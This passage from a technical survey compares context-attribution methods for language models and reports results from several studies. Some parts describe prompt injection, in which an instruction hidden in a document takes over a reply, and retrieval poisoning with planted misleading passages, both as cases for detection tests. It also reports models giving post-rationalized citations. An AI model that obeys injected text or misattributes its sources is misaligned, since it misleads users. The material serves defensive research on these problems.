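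Prompt injection provides a more independent test. In this attack, someone hides an instruction in a document to take control of the model's reply. ContextCite ranked the hidden instruction as the most influential sentence more than 95% of the time. Llama-3-8B also classified its own answers as correct or incorrect more accurately when given only the top-ranked sentences instead of the whole context.

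ContextCite is a good choice for explaining a few statements about a long document, particularly if the analyst has no access to the model's internals. It needs only the probability of a fixed response. Its scores measure the effect of deletion in log odds, so an analyst who needs to measure the information in a sentence's content in bits still has to choose replacements and average over them.

### AT2: learning from attention

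Running the model at least 32 times for every statement takes a lot of compute when there are many statements to explain. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) avoid this in *Learning to Attribute with Attention* by training a predictor once and reusing it. Their method, AT2, uses attention weights, which determine how much information a model takes from each earlier token when it computes the next one. A model has many attention heads, each with its own weights, and some heads' weights indicate a token's influence much better than others.

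In one example, Phi-3.5-mini used an account of an American football game to answer a question about a kicker's shortest field goal. One head in layer 19 attended strongly to "27", "21" and "25", the distances of his three field goals, while two other heads attended to apparently unrelated words. Averaging all the heads would mix these useful and useless signals.

AT2 instead learns a coefficient for each head:

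score of a source = Σ θₕ · (average attention of head h from the statement to the source)

A source can be a token or a sentence. Training fits the coefficients θ so that the summed scores predict the effect of removing random sets of tokens. It uses 2,000 examples with 32 removals each, which takes about 64,000 runs of the model. Afterwards, scoring a new statement takes less than half the time of a single run. After roughly 2,000 statements, the total compute, including training, is lower than that of ContextCite at 32 runs per statement.

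Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on 400 examples from each of six datasets. They traced answers from Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini to documents. For a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that reasons before it answers, they also traced answers to the reasoning. AT2 performed about as well as ContextCite's approach with many removals, and better than gradients or average attention. Coefficients learned from a general collection of instructions worked nearly as well as those learned from the task.

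AT2 suits an organisation that runs its own model and wants attributions for every reply. It requires access to the attention weights, which most commercial interfaces don't provide, and it must be retrained for each new model. Because it is trained on the effects of removing tokens, any faults in the analyst's removal method also affect its attributions.

### Jacobian Scopes: gradients of the prediction

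*Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that calculates how much a tiny change in each token's embedding would change the model's final internal state, from which the model computes the next-token distribution. The Jacobian is the matrix of these rates of change. The method doesn't require removing tokens or any training.

The three versions measure how prompt tokens affect different aspects of the prediction. Semantic Scope measures the effect on the logit of one chosen token. In an example with Llama-3.2, the prediction "liberal" depended most on "Columbia" in the prompt, and "conservative" depended most on "the South". Temperature Scope measures the effect on how sharply the distribution peaks, which is useful when a model continues a series of numbers. Fisher Scope measures the effect on the whole distribution, so it is the closest of the three to the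 KL score.

The link between Fisher Scope and the KL score comes from a Taylor expansion. Let x be a token's embedding, δ a small change to it, and pᵢ the probability of output i. Then

ln p(i | x + δ) ≈ ln p(i | x) + gᵢᵀδ + ½ δᵀHᵢδ

where gᵢ contains the first derivatives of the log-probability and Hᵢ the second derivatives. The divergence from the original distribution to the changed one is the average of ln p(i | x) − ln p(i | x + δ), weighted by pᵢ. Because the probabilities always add up to one, the weighted average of the gᵢ is zero, so the first-order term disappears. For the same reason, the weighted average of −Hᵢ equals

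F = Σ pᵢ · gᵢgᵢᵀ

which is the Fisher information matrix. What remains is

KL( p(· | x) ‖ p(· | x + δ) ) ≈ ½ δᵀFδ

in nats. The KL score compares the actual prediction with an average over replacements instead of with one changed prediction. But if the embeddings of all the replacements were close together, the averaged prediction would be close to the prediction at their average embedding. The KL score would then be about ½ δᵀFδ, with δ as the difference between the token's embedding and that average.

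Real words are rarely that close, and the error can be large. The toy model has two outcomes, so its Fisher information with respect to the log odds is p(1 − p), or 0.09 when the probability of a no is 0.9. Changing the log odds by 0.1 gives an estimated divergence of 0.00045 nats, close to the exact value of 0.00046. Replacing "penicillin" with "peanuts" changes the log odds by 3.58, which gives an estimate of ½ × 0.09 × 3.58² = 0.58 nats, or 0.83 bits, about half the exact divergence of 1.65 bits.

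Even this estimate uses the true change in the log odds, whereas a gradient can only extrapolate that change from the slope at the original word. When the model is very confident, the slope may be close to zero even though another word would reverse the answer. Also, most small changes to an embedding don't correspond to any word. Liu and colleagues describe their scores as valid only very close to the input.

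Fisher Scope also makes an approximation by keeping only the direction in the model's final state that affects the distribution most. In Llama-3.2 1B, this direction accounted for about 37% of the total sensitivity, and ten directions accounted for about 65%. Using more directions hardly improved the results of a deletion test, and each additional direction requires another backward pass, the calculation that produces the gradients.

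Liu and colleagues ran this test on six models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. They replaced the embeddings of the top 5, 10 and 20% of tokens with zeros and recorded the change in the log-probability of the correct next word. They used 1,000 LAMBADA passages, in which the last word depends on the whole text, and 1,000 translations from German. The table summarises the changes for the three larger models on LAMBADA; more negative values are better.

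| Method | Llama-3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 3B | Gemma-3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | −0.23 | −0.29 | −0.29 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.67 | −1.39 | −1.43 |
| Input × Gradient | −1.12 | −1.39 | −1.70 |
| Semantic Scope | −1.16 | −1.34 | −1.78 |
| Temperature Scope | −1.17 | −1.55 | −1.78 |
| Fisher Scope | −1.17 | −1.41 | −1.81 |

Fisher Scope matched or beat Integrated Gradients and Input × Gradient in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, though often by a small margin. The other two versions were less consistent. On translations with Gemma-3 4B, Temperature Scope reached only −0.99, compared with −1.20 for both Integrated Gradients and Fisher Scope.

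Liu and colleagues find it notable that Fisher Scope does so well without using the correct word, even though the test measures that word's probability. They conclude that influence on the whole distribution is a better sign of causal importance than influence on one logit. For some passages, there may be a simpler explanation. If the model already gives the correct word most of the probability, a change in the distribution is mainly a change in that word's probability. The study also didn't include any method that removes or replaces tokens, so its results can't be used to compare Fisher Scope with ContextCite or a score in bits.

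Its main advantage is speed. For one example on an ordinary workstation graphics card, the normal run took 0.069 seconds and the backward pass another 0.027. The method is useful for a first look at every token in a prompt when the analyst has the model's weights. The analyst can then check the highest-ranked words by actually replacing them.

### Tests with a known answer

All the tests so far judge an attribution by altering the prompt, so they can go wrong if the altered text is unnatural or if the model has already learned the fact. In *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, Sun, Atanasova and colleagues instead created prompts where the source of the answer could be identified. One question is where the football club Newport County has its headquarters. The model has learned that the answer is Newport, but a passage in the prompt places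 the club in Ankara. If the model answers "Ankara", it must have used the passage.

Other prompts contained an irrelevant passage with a different city, two passages with conflicting false answers, or one irrelevant and one false passage. The researchers applied four methods to five models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, using four datasets. One method replaced each token with a padding token, another was Integrated Gradients, and a third used the attention weights of one head in the last layer. The fourth, the researchers' own MechLight, also uses the attention weights of one head, but selects the head that most favours the model's answer over the competing one.

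They then tested how well the scores of the five top-ranked tokens predicted which source the model had used. With two conflicting or mixed passages, MechLight's scores removed 24.9% of the uncertainty about the source, and the padding method's scores removed 17.9%. With a single false passage, the padding method did slightly better, removing 19.8% compared with MechLight's 16.5%, while Integrated Gradients and last-layer attention each removed about 9%.

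MechLight's results may be too favourable. It selects a different head depending on whether the model answered from the passage or from memory, and the test then uses the resulting scores to predict which of the two happened. The other methods don't receive this information.

The researchers also recorded the rank of the token containing the answer, such as "Ankara", and averaged one divided by the rank. A value of 1 would mean the token always ranked first. With two passages, MechLight averaged 0.526, Integrated Gradients 0.436 and last-layer attention 0.162. Integrated Gradients was therefore fairly good at finding the answer in the text but poor at showing whether the model had used it.

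All four methods did worse on longer passages. They were also biased by position. The padding method and Integrated Gradients favoured the later of two passages, while the two attention methods favoured the earlier one. The poor results of Integrated Gradients and last-layer attention surprised Sun and colleagues, because both had scored well on ordinary faithfulness tests. Scoring well on those tests therefore does not guarantee that a method can identify the source of an answer.

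None of the four methods was a mutual-information score; mutual information was used only to measure how much the attribution scores revealed about the source. A score in bits might work poorly on some of these prompts, because predictable tokens score low. For example, the passage about Newport County mentions "Ankara, Turkey", and "Turkey" makes "Ankara" easier to guess, so it would be better to replace the two words as one span.

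### Irrelevant text in long prompts

Zhang, Wang and colleagues used much longer prompts in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*. They hid a sentence such as "The password to get into the zone of Hagazin is 'Yin'" in unrelated text and asked the model for the password. After checking that the model answered correctly, they calculated the hit ratio, the share of the total attribution that went to the system prompt, the hidden sentence and the question. The rest went to the unrelated text, which should not affect the answer.

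The methods included two that use gradients, two that combine or alter attention, a Shapley-value method and AT2, and they were tested mostly on the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2. Even in the shortest prompts, more than half of the total attribution went to irrelevant text. In some prompts of 10,000 tokens, that share exceeded 90%. Beyond 2,000 tokens, several methods were close to a baseline that gives every token the same score. In an example with AT2, much of the attribution to irrelevant text went to punctuation and common words such as "the" and "of".

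These figures may overstate the problem for someone who looks only at the top of a ranking. Suppose each of 100 relevant tokens has a score of 1 and each irrelevant token has 0.1. In a prompt of 500 tokens, 71% of the total goes to the relevant ones. In a prompt of 10,000 tokens, the share falls to 9%, although every relevant token still ranks above every irrelevant one. This may explain why AT2 did poorly here but well in tests that removed only the top few sources. The hit ratio matters more when an analyst adds up scores over whole documents, because thousands of small errors can then outweigh one important sentence.

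Zhang and colleagues propose a method that searches for the smallest adjustment to the model's attention that makes the answer more probable. They report that it is 10 to 30% more accurate than existing methods and works on prompts of up to 10,000 tokens. They also designed the test, so results on other researchers' tests would be useful.

This study did not test a mutual-information score either. KL scores are never negative, so small errors would accumulate in the same way. For example, 9,900 irrelevant tokens with 0.001 bits each add up to 9.9 bits. The number of runs is another obstacle, since a full sum over a vocabulary of 50,000 at 10,000 positions takes 500 million. Scoring sentences instead would be feasible, because 400 sentences with 33 alternatives each would take about 13,200 runs per prompt.

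## Readings of the scores that mislead

A correctly calculated score can still lead a reader to a wrong conclusion. The formulas do not establish that a passage with a low score is irrelevant, that a passage with a high score supports the answer, or that any score describes how the model arrived at its answer.

### Low scores for facts the model already knows

Suppose a prompt asks for the capital of Slovenia and includes the sentence "Ljubljana is the capital of Slovenia." One model gives "Ljubljana" a probability of 0.9 without the sentence and 0.99 with it, so the sentence has a pointwise score of log₂(0.99 / 0.9) = 0.138 bits. A second model, which never learned the fact, gives "Ljubljana" a probability of 0.05 without the sentence and 0.99 with it. The sentence now scores 4.307 bits, although it is equally relevant in both cases.

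The first score is low because a probability cannot exceed 1, which sets a limit:

pointwise score ≤ −log₂ p(answer without the passage)

For a probability of 0.9, the limit is 0.152 bits, however much the model uses the passage. The KL score of the sentence is also low, at 0.103 bits, when the answers are grouped into "Ljubljana" and everything else. The entropy ceiling on single tokens is a separate limit that depends on how predictable the token is, not on how predictable the answer is.

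Log odds, which ContextCite uses, have no such limit. In base 2, the sentence raises the first model's log odds by 3.46 and the second model's by 10.88, about three times as much, whereas the second model's pointwise score is about 31 times the first's. If the first model's probability stayed at exactly 0.9, the sentence would score zero on all these measures.

In *TracLLM*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) suggest calculating the answer's probability without any context. If it is high, they infer that the model's internal knowledge also contributed to the answer.

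However, an empty context may not be the best comparison. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites a finding by Cheng and colleagues that, in over 60% of cases, six models did not use an answer they had learned when the prompt contained a passage, even an irrelevant one. If an unrelated passage lowers the probability of "Ljubljana" from 0.9 to 0.3, the sentence about Slovenia scores log₂(0.99 / 0.3) = 1.722 bits compared with that passage. The probability is therefore worth calculating both with no passage and with an unrelated one of similar length.

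The model's own earlier words can also make an answer probable. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a response beginning "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The birth year comes from the context, but an attribution of the second sentence may not identify any source, because the model can calculate the age from the first. If "34" has a probability of 0.95 after "1990" even without the context, the context cannot score more than 0.074 bits for it. Scoring both sentences together avoids this.

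### Putting passages into the weights

Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, studied the problem by controlling part of what the models knew. They fine-tuned LLaMA 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 32B on cybersecurity documents using LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights. Without any context, accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose from 42.2% to 76.6% for LLaMA 3 8B and from 53.8% to 96.8% for Qwen3 8B.

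Their dataset has 1,987 of these questions, each with six passages. Three come from the fine-tuning documents, so their content is available in both the prompt and the weights. The other three come from documents the researchers left out of the fine-tuning. From each set of documents, they retrieved ten candidate passages that resembled the question and its correct answer, had GPT-4o rate their relevance, and kept the top three. They shuffled the six passages and had GPT-4o join them into one continuous text.

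Trinh and colleagues tested ContextCite, TokenShapley and two other attribution methods. AttriBoT estimates the effect of removing each passage in turn, using less computation than the full calculation. TracLLM scores groups of passages and repeatedly splits the best ones.

The first metric measures how much the k highest-ranked passages matter to the original model. It uses the gain in accuracy from the full context, which is the accuracy with all passages minus the accuracy with none:

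utility = (accuracy with only the top k − accuracy with no passages) / gain

removal impact = (accuracy with all passages − accuracy without the top k) / gain

For LLaMA 3 8B, TracLLM's top passage alone recovered 50% of the gain, and removing it lost 75%. The base-model context attribution score is the square root of the product of these two fractions, √(0.50 × 0.75) = 0.61.

The second metric compares each method's ranking of the passages before and after fine-tuning, and a score of 1 means the rankings are identical. Half of the score depends on whether the same passage comes first, a quarter on how much the top two overlap, an eighth on how much the top three overlap, and so on.

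| Method | LLaMA 3 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| TokenShapley | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| AttriBoT | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| TracLLM | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.37 |

Trinh and colleagues conclude that the rankings depend on the model's stored knowledge as well as on the context. Agreement between the rankings is very low, since two random rankings of six passages would average about 0.33 on this measure. But agreement this close to chance may also mean the rankings were unstable to begin with. All six passages are on the topic of the question, so several may have nearly equal scores, and any small change to the model could reorder them. Fine-tuning the same models on unrelated documents would show how much agreement to expect when the relevant knowledge stays the same.

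The third metric, the attribution preservation score, is the harmonic mean of the first two, and no method exceeded 0.48. TracLLM had the highest base-model score in seven of nine combinations of model and k, but the lowest or joint lowest agreement on all three models. Some of the underlying figures look unstable. On LLaMA 3 8B, for example, the utility of TokenShapley's choices fell from 0.59 with two passages to 0.30 with three, although the third passage only added text.

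The scores themselves are clearer evidence of the ceiling. After fine-tuning, they shifted down for the three methods that use the probability of the response, as expected if the answers had become more probable without the passages. TokenShapley's scores, which come from internal representations, changed only slightly overall. But its rankings on the two smaller models agreed barely better than ContextCite's, which suggests that the ceiling is not the only reason the order changed.

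### Telling the two sources apart

The fourth metric, source separation precision, is the share of passages that a method correctly labels as coming from documents used in fine-tuning or from documents left out. The attribution methods don't produce these labels, so Trinh and colleagues added rules that derive them from the scores. For AttriBoT and TokenShapley, a passage with at least a sixth of the total score counts as influential through the context, and any other passage counts as already known. The rules for ContextCite and TracLLM also use the model's ability to give the response without context.

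The two kinds of passage were equally common, so guessing would be right half the time. The best result was 0.52, for TokenShapley on LLaMA 3 8B. The conversion rules are crude, since they label an irrelevant passage as known. But the researchers tried every threshold on the two smaller models, and the scores still separated the sources no better than chance.

The choice of questions makes this result less surprising. The metric uses only questions that the fine-tuned model answers correctly without context and the original model does not, so the fine-tuned model doesn't need any of the six passages. The ceiling depends on how probable the answer already is, so it limits all six scores in much the same way, whether or not the model saw the passages in training. The labels also show only whether a passage was in the fine-tuning documents. The original models answered 42 to 54% of the questions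 correctly without context, so they may have known some of the facts in the other passages too.

Trinh and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning is a stand-in for knowledge gained in ordinary training, and recommend repeating the tests with other fine-tuning methods and settings. Their study is good evidence that these scores cannot identify where a model's knowledge came from, but weaker evidence about how much prior knowledge changes a ranking.

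### Influence and support

These metrics are based on the view of Trinh and colleagues that a passage containing the knowledge needed for a correct answer should score high even if the same knowledge is in the model's weights. In their example, a programming assistant answers a question about pandas, a data-analysis library. A documentation passage correctly states that the function df.append() works in version 1.x. If the model already knows this, the passage may score close to zero, and software that discards low-scoring passages would delete the evidence a user needs to check the answer.

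Two years earlier, Cohen-Wang and colleagues had noted that such low scores may seem unintuitive but follow from what ContextCite measures. They distinguish contributive attribution, which finds the sources that cause a model to make a statement, from corroborative attribution, which finds the sources that support the statement. If a model would have given the same answer without a passage, the passage's influence score should be low, and a ranking by influence should change when the model learns the passage's content.

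This reply is correct for scores in bits. They measure how much the passage changes the model's predictions, which is little when the answer was already probable. A method that still gave a high score in that case would have to measure something else, such as whether the passage implies the answer. But Trinh and colleagues are right that a low score does not prove the model didn't use the passage. The model may have taken the answer from the passage, even though it would have produced the same answer from its training if the passage were missing. Similarly, when a prompt contains two copies of a fact, the model can use either one.

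Influence and support therefore need separate checks. The analyst can measure influence with a score. To test support, the analyst can have a person, or a model trained for this kind of judgment, decide whether the passage implies the answer.

| | The passage implies the answer | The passage does not imply the answer |
|---|---|---|
| High score | The model probably took the answer from the passage | The model misread the passage or followed an instruction in it |
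| Low score | The model knew the answer, or other text made it probable | The passage is probably irrelevant |

### High scores for false and misleading text

Suppose the prompt about Slovenia instead includes the sentence "The capital of Slovenia is Oz", which raises the probability of "Oz" from 0.1 to 0.9. The sentence has a pointwise score of 3.170 bits for that answer, more than 20 times the maximum for a true sentence about Ljubljana. Information measures how much a passage changes the prediction, and a false statement can change it as much as a true one. When a model already predicts the correct answer with high probability, false passages tend to score higher, because true ones can't change the prediction much.

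In a well-known case, Google's AI-written search summary suggested adding glue to pizza sauce when a user asked about cheese that wouldn't stick. Wang and colleagues trace the suggestion to a joke in a Reddit comment that the system had retrieved as context.

TracLLM is designed to find the text responsible after a response has gone wrong. It divides the context into groups of passages, scores each group, keeps the highest-scoring groups and splits them in half, repeating this until each remaining group is a single passage. A group's score is the largest of three values: its effect on the response when it is the only context, twice the effect of removing it, and a version of the Shapley value that averages only the largest 20% of its contributions. This score helps to find the text responsible, but it does not measure an amount of information.

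Wang and colleagues added five misleading passages per question to a database from which the model received 50 passages. TracLLM's top five included 89% of the misleading passages on one set of questions and about 80% on two others. Removing one passage at a time found only 24% on the first set, because the misleading passages were redundant with each other. In another test on these questions, with three misleading passages, the model gave the planted answer 50% of the time. Removing the five passages that TracLLM ranked highest reduced this to 7%, close to the 5% without any planted text.

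These tests start from an answer already known to be wrong, so the top-ranked passages are suspected of causing the error. If the answer had been right, the same ranking would have listed its best evidence, with equally high scores.

Text that is irrelevant to the answer can also get a high score. In an example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, a model correctly reports that the third quarter of an American football game was scoreless. When ContextCite scored single words, "scoreless" in the sentence about the third quarter came first with 14.1. The same word in an irrelevant sentence about the first quarter came second with 7.09.

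A high-scoring passage may be misleading the model if it overturns an answer the model gave confidently without it. The passage may also contain newer information than the model's training data, so the changed answer is only a reason to look more closely. Checking whether the passage implies the answer would catch the sentence about the first quarter and an injected instruction such as "answer Oz". It would not catch the joke about glue or the false sentence about Slovenia, because each states what the model repeats. The analyst has to compare those claims with an independent source.

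### The model's own citations

When an assistant cites a passage, a reader may assume that the model used it to produce the answer. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful only if the passage both supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. They call it post-rationalization when a model instead answers from memory and then looks for a matching passage, and they found evidence of this for up to 57% of citations.

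Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with a control. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct five passages per question and asked for one citation per sentence. They then copied four words from a sentence of the model's answer to the end of a passage it had not cited, and ran the prompt again. In one case, the model had named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. After they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary instead.

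The citation moved to the altered passage for 14.0, 9.1 and 14.8% of statements on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. Without the added words, the prompt is identical to the original, so the control rate is zero. The control matters more in another version of the test, where the researchers added words to a passage that the answer already cited for a different sentence. The answer cited that passage 100% of the time before the change and 79 to 90% of the time after it, so the high rate after the change doesn't show that the added words attracted the citation.

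The 57% figure is not directly comparable with these rates because Wallat and colleagues used a different model, had no such control, and counted only answers in which the added words reappeared. A moved citation shows that a few matching words can determine which passage a model cites. It doesn't prove that the original citation was unfaithful, since the article about Ledger may well have influenced the first answer. Three versions of the model that other researchers had trained with rewards for correct answers had similar rates, between 12.8% and 14.7% on the first set of questions.

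An analyst can test a citation by calculating the score of the cited passage. If the score is low because the answer was already probable, the passage may still give the reader good reason to believe the answer, but there is no evidence that the answer depended on it.

### The same scores from different mechanisms

Wallat and colleagues use the question "What is the capital of Germany?" to show that a model's output alone isn't enough to determine whether its answer came from the document it cites. A model may read "Berlin" in a document and cite it, or recall "Berlin" from training and cite the same document because it agrees. The answer and citation are the same in both cases. Removing the document may not distinguish them either, because a model that had read the answer there could fall back on its memory.

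The same limitation applies when a word has a high score. Suppose two models give the same probabilities as the toy model for the amoxicillin question. The first has learned that amoxicillin is a penicillin and that an allergy to one penicillin is a reason to avoid the others. The second has only learned that "No" is a likely reply when the words "penicillin" and "amoxicillin" occur together. The scores depend only on the output probabilities, so "penicillin" has a KL score of 0.422 bits in both models.

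More prompts can sometimes distinguish such models. If the patient is "not allergic to penicillin", the first model should call amoxicillin safe, while the second would still tend to reply "No". Each test rules out some explanations, but different internal processes can give the same outputs on every prompt the analyst tries. If the analyst has only altered prompts and recorded outputs, an explanation that describes reasoning steps, such as "the model recognised the drug family", goes beyond the evidence.

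Looking inside the model is not enough by itself. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, trained small classifiers to predict whether an answer came from the prompt or from memory. The classifiers used the activations of three models, which are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes a text. The researchers removed the answer from the passage when a model could recall the fact, and left the answer in when the model could not. The best classifiers reached an F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, of 0.92 to 0.93 at the first word of the response and up to 0.96 at the end of the answer. Classifiers that saw only the text of the passages reached about 0.65 to 0.68.

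A classifier that predicts from the model's activations whether an answer came from the prompt or from memory could be a useful check on a low score, without altering the prompt. However, the passage contained the answer only in the training examples labelled as coming from the prompt, so the classifier may partly detect whether the answer is present rather than whether the model used it. The training examples also exclude the hardest case, where the answer is in both the passage and the model's memory. And even if the activations contain information about the source, the model may not use it to answer.

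### What an intervention on activations adds

Researchers can test whether an internal component affects the answer by changing its activations. One technique, activation patching, copies activations from one run into another. In the toy model, the researcher records one attention head's output in the penicillin run, then runs the peanut prompt with the recorded output in place of the head's own. If the probability of a no rises from 0.2 to 0.76, compared with 0.9 in the penicillin run, the head's output was enough to restore 80% of the difference in probability between the two prompts.

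The reverse test puts the head's values from the peanut run into the penicillin run. If the probability of a "no" barely falls, other parts of the model can supply the same information, so the head is sufficient for most of the effect but not necessary. Patching many components this way can show how information about the allergy travels through the model to the answer, which a score for the word "penicillin" cannot show.

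An intervention could also distinguish the two imaginary models. Suppose researchers find a pattern of activations that several penicillins share and other drugs lack. They could add it to the activations for "ibuprofen" in a prompt about a patient with a penicillin allergy. If the model then advises against ibuprofen, that is evidence that it uses a representation of the drug family. A model that only associates two particular words should not respond this way.

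When a passage conflicts with the model's memory, earlier research suggests where to intervene. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* describes attention heads that fail to retain information from the context. It also describes feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, overwriting that information with stored knowledge. Patching each of them would show which one accounts for a particular wrong answer. But Brink and colleagues point out that a conflict mixes up where an answer came from with how the model resolves a disagreement. A component that determines whether the model answers "Ljubljana" or "Oz" may not affect the answer when the passage and the model's memory agree.

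Interventions require access to the model's internals and have some of the same problems as altered prompts. Copied activations may be inconsistent with the rest of the run and put the model in a state that no real prompt would produce. Redundant components can hide each other's effects, just as repeated facts in a prompt do. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that removing most neurons in the layers examined did not significantly change the predictions, and that two methods for finding the knowledge behind a prediction, one based on training examples and one on neurons, gave different explanations. The analyst should therefore repeat an intervention on several pairs of prompts and patch groups of components as well as single ones.
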